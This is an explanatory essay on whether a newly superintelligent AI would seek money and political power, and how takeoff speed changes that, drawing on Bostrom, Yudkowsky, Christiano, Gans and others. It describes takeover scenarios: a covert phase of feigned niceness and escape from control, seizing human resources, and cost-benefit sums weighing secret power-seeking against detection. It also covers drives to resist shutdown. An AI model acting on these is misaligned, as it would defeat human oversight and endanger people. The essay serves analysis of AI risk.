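# Would a newly superintelligent AI need to take over existing money and political power? How the speed of takeoff changes the answer

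## What is the question, and why does speed matter?

Superintelligence usually means an AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. Writers on AI risk often suppose that such a system would gain great power over the world, but they disagree about how. Part of the disagreement is about whether it would need to acquire existing money and political influence, as an ambitious person would, or could ignore both. Which is more likely depends on how fast the AI became superintelligent, and on how fast factories, power stations and institutions changed along with it.

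Two imaginary cases at opposite ends of the range show how equally intelligent AIs could differ in how long they depend on people. In the first, an AI passes human ability on a Monday, and by Friday it has built everything it needs to keep running and growing: a power supply, chip factories, and machines that repair other machines. It would not need money, because it could make anything it might otherwise buy. In the second, an AI spends ten years on rented computers. Human technicians replace its failed parts, a utility company supplies its electricity, and a court could order the whole operation shut down. This AI has bills to pay and good reason to influence whoever writes the rules for data centres.

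### Ability, speed and dominance

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in calling a system superintelligent when its cognitive abilities substantially exceed human performance across virtually all domains. This definition covers only ability, not what the AI owns or which machines it controls, so a superintelligent AI could still be unable to do a simple physical task such as changing a fuse.

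*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as summarized in *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading notes by the researcher Katja Grace, calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months to years, and slow if it lasts decades to centuries. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, uses only two classes, "hard" and "soft". A soft takeoff may last only months or years, which Bostrom would call moderate.

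Behind the three classes Bostrom has a simple model:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make progress with that effort. At first people supply the effort. At a point Bostrom calls crossover, the AI itself begins to supply most of it. Suppose that from then on the effort grows in proportion to the AI's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is only linear. Bostrom expected recalcitrance to fall, and he concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he didn't rule out a slow one.

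Grace did not think the argument held. She mainly doubted that a project would reach crossover, the point where it becomes the main source of its own improvement, because projects ordinarily speed up their own progress very little. If Google made searching 10 per cent faster, and its staff spent 0.5 per cent of their hours searching, the company's next improvements would come only 1.0005 times as fast.

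The *transition period* is the time when an AI is already more capable than people but still needs things that people control. It lasts a few days in the first opening case and a decade in the second.

A contest for power might end with one side gaining a *decisive strategic advantage*, which Bostrom, as quoted by a reader under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), defines as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Readers there disagreed about whether even the early American monopoly on atomic bombs met this demanding standard, since the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry.

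*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) describes a *singleton* as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control matters such as taxation and territory. An agent with a decisive strategic advantage might never use it, and a singleton could arise by consent, since Bostrom counts a democratic world republic as one. He also thought that a superintelligent machine in that position might be almost undetectable in daily life. An AI could therefore govern the world without holding a recognised political office.

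### The argument in premises

The case for a link between speed and power has four premises and a conclusion.

1. An AI with far-reaching goals has reason to gather resources.
2. Money and political office are claims on what other people make and do.
3. Such claims are useful to an AI only while it needs those people, or while they could stop it.
4. The speed of takeoff affects how long that time lasts.
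5. Therefore a slow takeoff gives an AI reason to pursue money and office, and a fast takeoff may not.

Money is a claim on other people, so it can lose its use when its holder doesn't need them. In a comment on Grace's post, a reader called diegocaleiro imagined becoming 10,000 times better at building houses. If he built a house only for himself, the local economy would not grow until he started selling others. He compared a superintelligence to a large island whose extensive internal trade doesn't show up in the outside economy. Such an AI could be immensely productive without ever handling money. Political office has the same limit, because a minister's orders only affect people who obey ministers.

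In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) applies similar reasoning to human rulers. Governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which gave citizens some power over them. Rulers who get their money from oil can ignore their people, and often do. An AI that no longer needed human work would be in roughly the same position toward everyone.

The clause about stopping the AI matters separately because an AI might own enough machinery to maintain itself while armies could still destroy that machinery. It would have no use for wages, but influence over the people who command those armies would be very useful. The speed of takeoff also determines how long people have to react. Sarma points out that a soft takeoff may leave opportunities to intervene if the first systems turn out to have serious design flaws. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence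 Explosion* predicts that rapid AI progress would force people to make decisions much faster than human institutions are designed to. An AI has more reason to win people over or get around them when they have more time to notice a problem and act on it.

Each step of the argument can fail. The claim that an AI would gather resources rests on the theory of instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve other goals. An AI with narrow or short-lived aims might be an exception. Whether claims on people could lose their value within days depends on what a fast takeoff would make physically possible. If days are too few, we need to ask how many years AI systems would take to become *self-sufficient*, meaning able to maintain and multiply themselves if every human vanished, and what an AI would do in those years. The clause about stopping the AI depends on whether human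 threats and offers would still influence it. Forecasts of takeoff speed help us judge which half of the conclusion applies. Tests of present AI systems give a first idea of whether an AI that sought money and influence would get any.

### Three speeds under one word

People use "takeoff" for at least three processes: growth in AI ability, growth in automated industry, and adoption of AI by firms and governments. The question's premise about speed combines these into one quantity.

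Bostrom's classes measure ability, and Sarma wrote his note partly to insist on this point. Takeoff speed is the rate at which the AI's intelligence changes, and it does not directly measure the changes that people see around them. He blamed the confusion on the phrase "intelligence explosion", which makes readers picture something like a nuclear chain reaction. He also argued that a hard takeoff would disrupt the world less than a soft one, because more intelligent systems would act with more precision and insight. That argument assumes that designers get the AI's values right, so it does not apply to a *misaligned* AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The distinction between the AI's intelligence and its visible effects holds whether or not the AI is aligned. An AI could become superintelligent overnight while the same people still ran the same ports, power stations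 and chip factories.

*Industrial takeoff*, the rapid growth of automated factories, robots and power supply, happens on a different timescale. Binder used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. He found that output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction delays. Reaching full automation would take longer, because autonomous robots and the machine tools to build them are scarce. In his model of this build-out, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two.

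Binder assumed no new technology and no superintelligence, so a superintelligent engineer might beat these figures. But the person who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), to the Effective Altruism Forum fairly objected that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible and gives very little evidence of how likely it is.

Adoption can lag behind AI ability or move faster than industrial change. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when ordinary products use it, and when it measurably affects society. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, though signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller change than rebuilding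 a factory. The RAND team also warn that a sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own deployment.

An AI that depends on people gains access through adoption, because firms and ministries that use it bring it into their decisions. A slow takeoff leaves a lot of time for this. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a world in which AI has already changed the economy, and probably society, well before any system is superhuman.

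Some definitions mix these processes. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, as Sarma and colleagues report, calls a takeoff slow if the economy doubles its output over four years before it first doubles in one. Suppose that AI went from human level to superintelligence in two days, and that industry then grew along the lines of Binder's build-out. Bostrom's classes would make that a fast takeoff, and Christiano's test would probably make it a slow one. (The comparison is loose, because Binder counts physical goods and makes no attempt to convert them into GDP.)

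The argument depends on the gap between two dates. Let A be the date when an AI passes people in ability, and B the date when automated industry can sustain it without them. The transition period lasts B − A, and there is none if B comes first. Invented figures show how poorly takeoff speed can predict the length of this period. If an AI goes from human level to superintelligence in two days and industry needs eight years to catch up, the superintelligence depends on people for almost eight years. If the climb takes twenty years and industry can sustain AI after fifteen, the system that finally reaches superintelligence does not need people, so only its less capable predecessors had this reason to pursue money and office.

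The economist Robin Hanson argues for a sequence close to the second history. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he says that factory-made substitutes for almost all human workers could plausibly let the economy double every month or so. He adds that if an intelligence explosion requires machines at least as smart as people, it will come after that economic change.

The conclusion about slow and fast takeoffs is therefore a tendency with exceptions. It holds best where industry grows roughly in step with AI ability. The main reason to expect a link between the two is that a superintelligent AI could presumably speed up factory construction. How much it could do so depends on physics and supply chains, so we can't infer it from the speed of takeoff alone.

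### Needing power, wanting it, seizing it and being given it

An AI needs money or political office if it cannot reach its goals without them. It wants them if it acts to get them, whether or not it has feelings. An AI can do either without the other. An AI that a firm trained to maximise profit might keep accumulating money long after the money stopped being useful to it. An AI running on rented computers might need a steady income to survive but make no effort to secure one, because none of its goals extend beyond its current task.

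Seizing power means taking it against the will of those who hold it, and often requires allies. One of Grace's readers cited the Spanish conquests in the Americas as a case of a few hundred men with superior technology defeating an empire. Another objected that many local rebels had joined the Spanish. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that an AI would have such help too, and that its rise might look like a war between human factions in which it advised one side.

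In the same discussion, Christiano doubted that an AI would do well by theft. He thought an economically dominant firm was significantly more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to steal the world's resources without serious repercussions. If he is right, money is a poor substitute for political protection, and an AI facing years of dependence would have reason to seek both.

People could give an AI power without it ever seeking any. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) draws a parallel with the aristocracy, which controlled most capital and the political system at the start of the Industrial Revolution, just when factories and railways needed enormous investment. It still lost its relative power, in many countries peacefully. The parallel is imperfect because the aristocrats lost ground to other humans, who still needed food, work and neighbours,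 but it does show that owning the old sources of power guarantees little when the economy changes. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that people who hold control in name but cannot exercise it have already lost it. Evidence that an AI does not seek power therefore would not settle whether it ends up with power.

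## Why would an AI want money or office at all?

The usual argument begins with a robot whose only purpose is to play chess, which the AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that without special precautions, even with no greed or ambition, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) connects this to money, since the robot needs computers to run on and could use extra cash to buy chess books and hire tutors. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces the argument to the claim that anyone who wants to play good chess, and would play better with more resources, should try to get them. Much the same reasoning applies to an AI whose goal is to cure a disease.

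### Why resources serve almost any goal

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into a general theory with two parts. The *orthogonality thesis* is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a superintelligent AI might care only about calculating the digits of pi. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some intermediate aims would improve the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists five such aims: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources.

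Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that we wouldn't normally say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns. They do it because not doing it causes trouble that gets in the way of their other goals. An AI might likewise seek money or a seat on a regulator's board only because going without them would get in the way of its other goals.

People often gather far more than they need, and Bostrom attributes much of this to the pursuit of status, friends and influence. He argues that an AI with no society to impress could still have reason to gather more than the computers it needs to run on. With mature technology, it could turn matter and energy into whatever its goal required. More computation would let it think faster or for longer, and more material would let it build backups and defences. Even an AI that cared about only one small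 region of space could use resources from elsewhere to plan for that region and guard it. An AI with the goal of making 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it really had made 32, as long as it had no better use for them.

This argument relies heavily on resources being easy to acquire. Bostrom expected the effort required to fall radically once an AI could build a space probe that copies itself, because it would only need to build the first one. Agents that lack this technology, or the means to turn raw matter into useful infrastructure, may often find that acquiring more isn't worth the effort. The same may be true of agents competing with others of similar power, since a latecomer might find that its rivals have already taken everything within reach. Bostrom added that we do not yet fully understand how other superintelligences, if they exist, would change an AI's reasons.

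Bostrom's qualification applies to an AI in the transition period, because it can't turn a desert into computer chips and has to get them from the people who make them. His argument that an AI would gather matter and energy therefore gets stronger as money becomes less useful to the AI. During the transition, an AI has a different reason to want money, which is to pay for the use of other people's factories.

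### What money is worth to a singleton

Money is only a claim on other people, whereas energy can run a processor even if nobody else exists. This difference matters most for a singleton. The resources Bostrom expects a singleton to gather are all physical, such as space, matter and free energy. If it also had its own factories and machines, money would add nothing to what it could do, because it would have nobody to buy from except itself. Political office would also be redundant if people already had no power to disobey the AI.

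A singleton could still find wages a convenient way to get work done if it needed human workers, although it could also tax people or give them orders. It might keep prices as an accounting tool to decide whether to use steel for bridges or power stations, but it would not need to earn any money.

### When taking pays better than trading

An AI that wants something from people can trade for it or take it. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model in which the AI chooses whichever yields more.

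In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region. Actions can consume or produce resources, and some require the agent to already have certain resources. The agent scores each region's final state and follows the feasible plan with the highest total score. The important case is a region where people live but whose state doesn't matter to the agent, so every possible state of that region gets the same score.

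A "cheap lunch" in this model is a plan that may need resources to begin with but uses none up permanently and produces something new. The paper's example is solar panels, which take energy to make but later generate enough to replace it. Let *u* be the best total the agent can achieve in the other regions without additional resources. If a cheap lunch in the human region would provide the resources for a total higher than *u*, then every optimal plan involves gathering resources in the human region.

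Caring slightly about the region isn't enough to protect it. Suppose the best and worst states of the human region differ by Δu in the agent's scoring. The agent will still gather resources there whenever

value achievable elsewhere with those resources > u + Δu

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of 0s and 1s, in which the agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can permanently burn a digit to gain one unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a digit. If it doesn't care about a region, and there are enough 0s elsewhere to flip, it burns all of that region's digits or all but one. If it does care about the region, it turns nearly every digit into a 1 or burns it. Inhabitants who liked the original pattern would lose it in both cases.

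The model was partly a reply to Waser and Hall, who had argued that powerful AIs would behave ethically because they would benefit from cooperation and trade. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that an AI will trade only as long as it gains more by trading than by force or other means. They think it is reasonable to expect trade while the AI is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage would take what it wanted unless its goals gave it a reason not to.

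Powerful agents might not leave people alone just because resources are abundant, as Tipler suggested they would. An AI that could collect more sunlight in the asteroid belt might collect it on Earth too. To show that it would leave Earth alone, we would have to show that it would lose more than it gained by taking Earth's resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find this hard to believe, since a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day.

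The theorems describe a perfect planner that knows the consequences of everything it does. Other people appear in the model only as features of a region whose responses the agent can predict, so nobody bargains with it or surprises it by fighting back. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that a real system with limited intelligence might not find the plans that are best in the model. The model also doesn't specify when an AI would become strong enough to prefer taking resources. A slow industrial takeoff would probably delay that point, and money would stay useful to the AI in the meantime.

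### Starting with the weakest

A new AI might not be strong enough to take anything from anyone. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) therefore presents an economic model in which an AI that wants to make paperclips has to use resources to gain strength.

Gans uses a "jungle" economy, where anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. People have strengths *s* ranging from 0 to 1, and a person of strength *s* owns resources *f(s)*. The AI starts with no strength and no resources. Reaching strength *y* costs it *c(y)*, and it can then take the resources of everyone weaker than *y*. It chooses *y* to get the most from

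∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y)

The integral is the total owned by everyone weaker than *y*. If the next person's resources are always worth more than the extra resources needed to overpower them, the AI keeps going until it has taken everything.

An AI that plans to take what it wants has to take enough from weak people before it can overpower strong ones, so at each stage it needs enough resources for the next. Imagine that it has 10 units and needs 12 to overpower the next person. It can't proceed, even if that person owns 1,000 units. If it can earn 2 units by selling a service, it can. Money could therefore matter a great deal to such an AI, because a small income might get it past a stage where it would otherwise be stuck.

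The AI begins with nothing, so its first step can't require any resources. Gans notes that philosophers usually suppose it would start by persuading people or trading services with them.

He assumes that people in his jungle can't form coalitions. In real societies, police and courts protect even a poor pensioner, so robbing her can bring the AI into conflict with the state. This makes the early stages much harder than they look in his model, and it makes lawful income more attractive than theft until the AI is strong enough to defy a government.

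Gans then argues that a paperclip AI might choose not to become powerful at all. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other, specialised AIs, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. The paperclip AI would then have the same problem with this specialist that people have with the paperclip AI, because the specialist would have different goals, want more resources and be stronger than its creator. The specialist would take the paperclip AI's resources, and no paperclips would be made. The paperclip AI would foresee this and leave the specialist switched off. It would still create research AIs, because they couldn't overpower it.

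An AI that restrained itself in this way would get all its resources through voluntary trade, so it would have good reason to want money. It could become extremely rich, and Gans's argument doesn't rule out its paying people to influence governments on its behalf, since that wouldn't require a stronger AI.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that self-improvement means creating a separate AI with different goals. Gans considers that an AI might instead improve itself directly and commit its future self to its original goals. It would then have no specialist to fear and would lose that reason for restraint. He says his paper can't settle which is more likely. A superintelligence might also be better than people at giving another AI the goals it intended. Gans doubts this, because a specialist that thought its creator might still need it would refuse to switch itself off and would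 keep gathering power. But a superintelligence might solve problems that human researchers haven't, so his argument gives only limited reassurance.

### Useful to have, worth pursuing

All this assumes that an AI will try to get things that would be useful to it. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* describes the convergence claim as roughly the idea that many agents will find power useful for their goals "and hence" pursue it. Critics mainly dispute the inference that agents will pursue power because it would be useful to them.

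Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one. It would take time that he values more than the wealth, and he might fail. To predict whether an agent will pursue something useful, we need to know what it would give up and what else it could do instead. Suppose an AI's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources first would delay the milk.

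People often reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources at little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so a claim about an agent's costs is also a claim about its desires. If we can infer nothing about an agent's desires from its intelligence, we can't assume that its costs fall as its intelligence rises.

He tests the convergence thesis by imagining a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires someone has picked at random. Nobody has reason to expect her to prefer any possible world to any other, and learning how much she likes one world says nothing about how much she likes the rest. Gallow proves that for any two available actions, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. When there are more than two options or several stages, however, he does find some biases:

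- She is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance.
- She is more likely to preserve her current desires than to change them, at least in many simple decisions.
- She tends to choose actions that allow more choices later.

He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources.

Gallow illustrates the last bias with a game in which Sia is offered a different prize every day and can take it or wait. She is very likely to wait on the first day, because only one of her possible plans involves taking the first prize and all the others involve waiting. The bias may seem to favour money too, because cash keeps many options open, but earning money takes work, whereas Sia gives up nothing by waiting in this game. Gallow also shows that the bias can favour very imprudent choices. If surviving a round of Russian roulette led to another choice, and refusing to play ended the game,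 Sia would be likely to play.

Gallow's results depend on the AI's desires being chosen at random. He mentions the objection that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary, but sets it aside for the sake of argument. The objection matters a lot here because companies train AI systems to complete projects and make profits, and money usually helps with both. If training gives an AI anything like the goals its developers intended, it is more likely than Sia to find money useful, although Gallow's point about costs still applies to it.

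*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related distinction between Goal Realization, the claim that power would make an agent's goals easier to achieve, and Goal Pursuit, the claim that the agent will actually seek power. Agents have many goals and won't always sacrifice the others for one. To predict catastrophe, we would need to show that an AI cared so little about the consequences that it would completely disempower humanity to gain power. This is a strong objection to predictions of a violent takeover, but a much weaker one to the idea that an AI would earn money or advise a minister, because it could do both while caring a good deal about people.

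Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that the claim helps much in predicting what an agent will do. We can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing something about its goals. For example, owning a chip factory is more useful to an AI that wants to run more copies of itself, while advising a central bank is more useful to one that wants to prevent a recession. Tarsney finds that the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent with near-absolute power would hardly have to choose between the factory and the bank.

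His finding fits with Bostrom's qualification. The general theory is most useful for understanding an AI that is close to dominating the world and least useful for one that rents its computers. Practical needs, such as paying for electricity, are a better guide to the second kind. If its developer pays the bill, the AI doesn't need its own income, but it does need the developer to keep paying.

### How long would power take to pay for itself?

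The following calculation illustrates the effect of speed. It is invented and doesn't come from any of these works.

Let T be the number of months for which an AI depends on people, s the number of months it needs to gain some form of power, b the monthly benefit of having that power, and c the cost of getting it. The benefit begins after month s and ends when the AI no longer depends on people. If T is greater than s,

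gain = b × (T − s) − c

Otherwise the AI pays the cost and gets nothing back, so its gain is −c.

Suppose a plan to gain money or office sets an AI back 50 units (c), takes 6 months to work (s), and then brings in 10 units a month (b) until the AI no longer depends on people. If the AI depends on people for 2 months, it loses 50 because it becomes independent before the plan has worked. If it depends on them for 60 months, it gains 10 × 54 − 50 = 490. It breaks even at 11 months.

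The result also depends on the kind of power. Public office usually takes a long time to obtain, but an AI might earn a little money almost immediately. If a smaller plan takes 1 month and costs 5, and the benefit is still 10 a month, then even an AI that is dependent for only 2 months gets 1 month of benefit, for a net gain of 5. A faster takeoff would therefore rule out slow routes to power before quick ones.

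An AI might not know how long its dependence, T, will last. If it thinks T will be either 2 or 60 months, trying for the slower kind of power is worthwhile on average when the chance of 60 months is more than about 9 per cent, because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. An AI that expected a fast takeoff, but wasn't sure of it, might therefore still seek office in case takeoff was slow.

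Suppose that people have a 5 per cent chance of discovering the plan each month, starting in the first month, and that discovery ends the benefit. The AI then receives its benefit in month 7 only if it escapes detection for seven months, and the chance of that is 0.95⁷, or about 70 per cent. This risk reduces the AI's expected gain through month 60, after subtracting the cost, from 490 to about 81. If the monthly risk is 10 per cent, the AI can expect to lose about 2, and it would still lose if its dependence lasted forever. If people also impose a penalty worth 200 when they discover the plan, the 5 per cent risk turns the gain of 81 into a loss of about 110.

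A long period of dependence doesn't automatically make secret plans attractive, because people have more time to discover them. Open and lawful ways of gaining influence carry less of this risk, so a slow takeoff favours them more. The calculation doesn't include any deal the AI might make with the people who caught it.

Finally, an AI could spend money to end its dependence sooner, for example by building its own factories. Suppose it pays 100 to reduce T from 60 months to 36. The gain from power falls to 10 × 30 − 50 − 100 = 150, which is 340 less than before. But the AI also becomes independent 24 months earlier. If each month of independence is worth 20 to it, it gains 480, which outweighs the 340 it gave up. Such an AI would seek money mainly to stop needing it, so its interest in money would be a poor sign that it intended to remain part of the human economy.

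### Who enforces property?

The usefulness of money also depends on whether it keeps its value. Some writers expect capital, meaning money together with productive property such as factories and data centres, to matter more than ever once AI can do human work. It is hard to buy excellent work today, because investors can't always recognise talented people, and talented people often care about something other than pay. If AI workers could do the same jobs, anyone with enough money could run as many copies of the best one as they liked. Most people would also lose their main source of bargaining power, their labour. On this view, whoever owned capital when AI replaced human work could keep their advantage almost indefinitely.

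Opponents point to the aristocracy's loss of power during the Industrial Revolution. They argue that owners of existing capital can't easily invest in every new industry before it becomes important, and that small losses to newcomers accumulate. If each generation of industry replaces the last, and the original owners and their heirs keep 99 per cent of their share each time, they own about 37 per cent of the economy after 100 generations. If they keep half each time, they own about 3 per cent after five. Even where people remain the legal owners, AI managers who understand the business far better could make the real decisions.

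These positions differ on who would get rich, but both generally assume that somebody still enforces property rights. A share certificate is useful because courts recognise it and officials enforce their rulings. If people run the courts and police, an AI that wants a data centre has to buy it, rent it or influence its owner. An AI that commands the enforcers decides what everyone's property is worth, including that of human billionaires.

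Gans suggests that AIs might support property rights for their own protection. A weak AI has reason to want a law against theft, since stronger agents could otherwise take its resources. Several AIs with roughly equal power could also want such a law, and might use money to trade with one another long after they stopped needing human labour. Money would then keep its value as a claim on other AIs, but people would benefit only if the AIs enforced human property rights too.

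## Could a fast takeoff let an AI do without them?

The best-known argument that a fast takeoff could let an AI do without existing money and political power comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that a fast enough mind might get from thinking to manufacturing in about a week. It would need human services for the first step and nothing from people after that.

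### A week from thought to factory

In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI seeks "rapid infrastructure", a way to change the physical world on a large scale and at the AI's own pace. His main candidate is molecular nanotechnology, tiny machines that build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. He chose it because its basic operations are very fast and its parts are atoms, which are precise and plentiful. The AI works out a design, commercial services make the first components, and these form a crude machine that can build a better one.

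The AI would spend most of that week waiting for laboratories and couriers. If it thought a million times faster than a person, the week would feel like more than 19,000 years. Yudkowsky wondered whether it might pay extra for faster delivery. So even in this scenario, the AI would briefly need a small amount of money.

An AI might need little existing money or political power if it could build machines that copy themselves. Suppose the first machine takes an hour to make a copy of itself, and every copy does the same. After a day there would be more than 16 million machines, and the AI would have had to pay only for the first. Yudkowsky thought that an AI in this position would have no use for robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure, since people would be far too slow to respond.

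He acknowledged that he had made the story up and didn't know whether its details would work. He claimed more generally that a very capable planner would combine whatever methods were available and switch to another when one failed. This makes the argument hard to refute, because ruling out one route doesn't rule out the others. But it also means the story gives little evidence that any route takes only a week.

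Yudkowsky also had a safety reason for assuming that an AI would be extremely powerful. Engineers test a bridge design against loads heavier than they expect, and he thought AI designers should likewise reject any design that would hurt people if the AI had magic powers. This worst-case assumption is sensible for designers, but it doesn't predict how powerful an AI will be. Separately, he thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, though he admitted that he couldn't calculate how likely.

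### What Bostrom's AI needs money for

Bostrom's takeover scenario leaves more room for money. Katja Grace's notes *Superintelligence 8* (2014) summarise its four phases:

1. **Pre-criticality:** researchers build a "seed" AI, which becomes increasingly helpful at improving itself.
2. **Recursive self-improvement:** the AI becomes the main source of its own improvement, and its intelligence grows explosively.
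3. **Covert preparation:** it makes a robust long-term plan, pretends to be nice, and escapes human control if it needs to.
4. **Overt implementation:** it carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

By the end of the second phase the AI may have six "superpowers", which Bostrom defines as abilities that substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Intelligence amplification lets it keep improving itself, and strategizing lets it reach distant goals against opposition. Social manipulation wins it support, hacking gets it other people's computers and money, and technology research could give it weapons and surveillance. The sixth is economic productivity, which Bostrom includes because the AI could earn money and spend it on taking over the world.

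An AI with the other five would still have a reason to earn money during the covert phase. If it steals ten thousand processors while pretending to be nice, somebody will investigate, whereas a seller will welcome the purchase. Money is also useful to a planner that doesn't yet know what it will need, because it can pay for electricity today and laboratory work tomorrow.

But the need for secrecy limits how rich the AI can get. One of Grace's readers worried about an AI that made trillions of dollars trading shares. Another replied that the world would permanently close its stock markets, and make people buy shares in person and on paper, before it tolerated such dominance. An AI that earned modest sums and quickly spent them on equipment would attract less attention. A third reader worried more about an AI that ran a shipping business than one that traded shares, because it would know how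 to get things done in the physical world.

The covert phase therefore doesn't require the economic productivity of a superpower, which an AI would need only if it planned to win by out-earning the rest of the world. Yudkowsky's AI could probably manage on the budget of a small laboratory, and its developer might already be paying for that.

### Can one project outgrow everybody else?

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated that possibility in blog posts, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson imagined a firm called UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. It keeps the best ones to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate almost any industry. Hanson thought investors should be very sceptical of this plan, since firms usually get ahead by trading with others that are better at most things. Yudkowsky answered that UberTool's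 engineers would have the same brains after each round of improvements, whereas an AI that improved its own design would be better at making the next improvement.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, described the issue as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking ability an AI gets when it uses its existing ability to improve itself. He posed it as a set of open questions.

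A project would have to grow enormously to outproduce the world. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's earlier notes, readers considered an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity. Christiano pointed out that even this would leave it with a modest fraction of world output, and that after a 1,000-fold increase it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. The reader diegocaleiro thought outproducing everyone was too strong a requirement, because overpowering a few important armies would be enough.

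A 10,000-fold increase takes a little over 13 doublings. A project that doubles its productivity every week gets there in about three months, and one that doubles it every year takes 13 years. The slower project has a further problem, because its rivals have time to copy it. If rivals follow the same path after a delay, then

lead = 2^(copying delay / doubling time)

Suppose that rivals are always six months behind. If productivity doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as productive as they are. If it doubles every year, the leader is only 1.4 times as productive. To be 10,000 times ahead, it would have to double about every two weeks. (These are invented figures, and real rivals might catch up or give up.)

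Whether rivals can copy the leader depends partly on what it sells. The essay *Paths to singleton* distinguishes two cases. If an AI project makes the most money by selling its discoveries, then anyone with capital can buy them, and the project can only become dominant by getting rich in the ordinary way. If the discoveries are most useful to the project itself, it might eventually stop trying to maximise its wealth and put all its effort into becoming smarter, which could give it an insurmountable lead.

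So earning money can work against an AI that wants to dominate. Even if it keeps its methods secret and only rents out its services, a rich customer could use those services to build a competitor. In a fast takeoff, the AI could stop selling and lose only a few weeks of income. In a slow one, it might lose years of income and be unable to pay for its computers.

Trade also makes some improvements worthwhile. A single restaurant can't justify hiring a specialist to save half a cent on each sale, but a chain with thousands of branches can. *Paths to singleton* uses this example to show that the value of being slightly cleverer depends on the size of the market. An AI that cut itself off from the world economy would have a much smaller market, consisting only of itself.

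*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that Hanson expected the first AIs to be human brains copied into computers, which looks less likely now that machine learning has progressed so much faster than brain copying. His doubt about UberTool doesn't depend on that expectation, and it is most convincing for physical goods. An AI might conceivably improve its software 10,000-fold without help, but to produce steel it would still need either Yudkowsky's nanotechnology or somebody else's steelworks.

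### Weaker AIs would come first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) objects to the idea that a superintelligence would appear in a world otherwise like ours. Making a slightly worse version of something is usually easier, so somebody will probably make a slightly worse AI first. That AI would already transform the world, making the economy grow almost as fast as the better one could and giving its users almost as much military power.

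If so, the first superintelligence would face firms and armies that already used AIs nearly as good as itself. It would struggle to hack computers defended by those AIs, or to hide from them. It would have reason to trade with those AIs' owners, as firms do now. A surprise takeover depends on a large gap between the best AI and the next best, and Christiano argues that progress will normally fill such gaps.

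However, Christiano's argument could also make human workers less important to a superintelligence. If weaker AIs have transformed the economy, they may already run many of the factories and power stations. The new AI might then need far fewer people to operate them, but it would have more reason to want money because others would still own things it needed.

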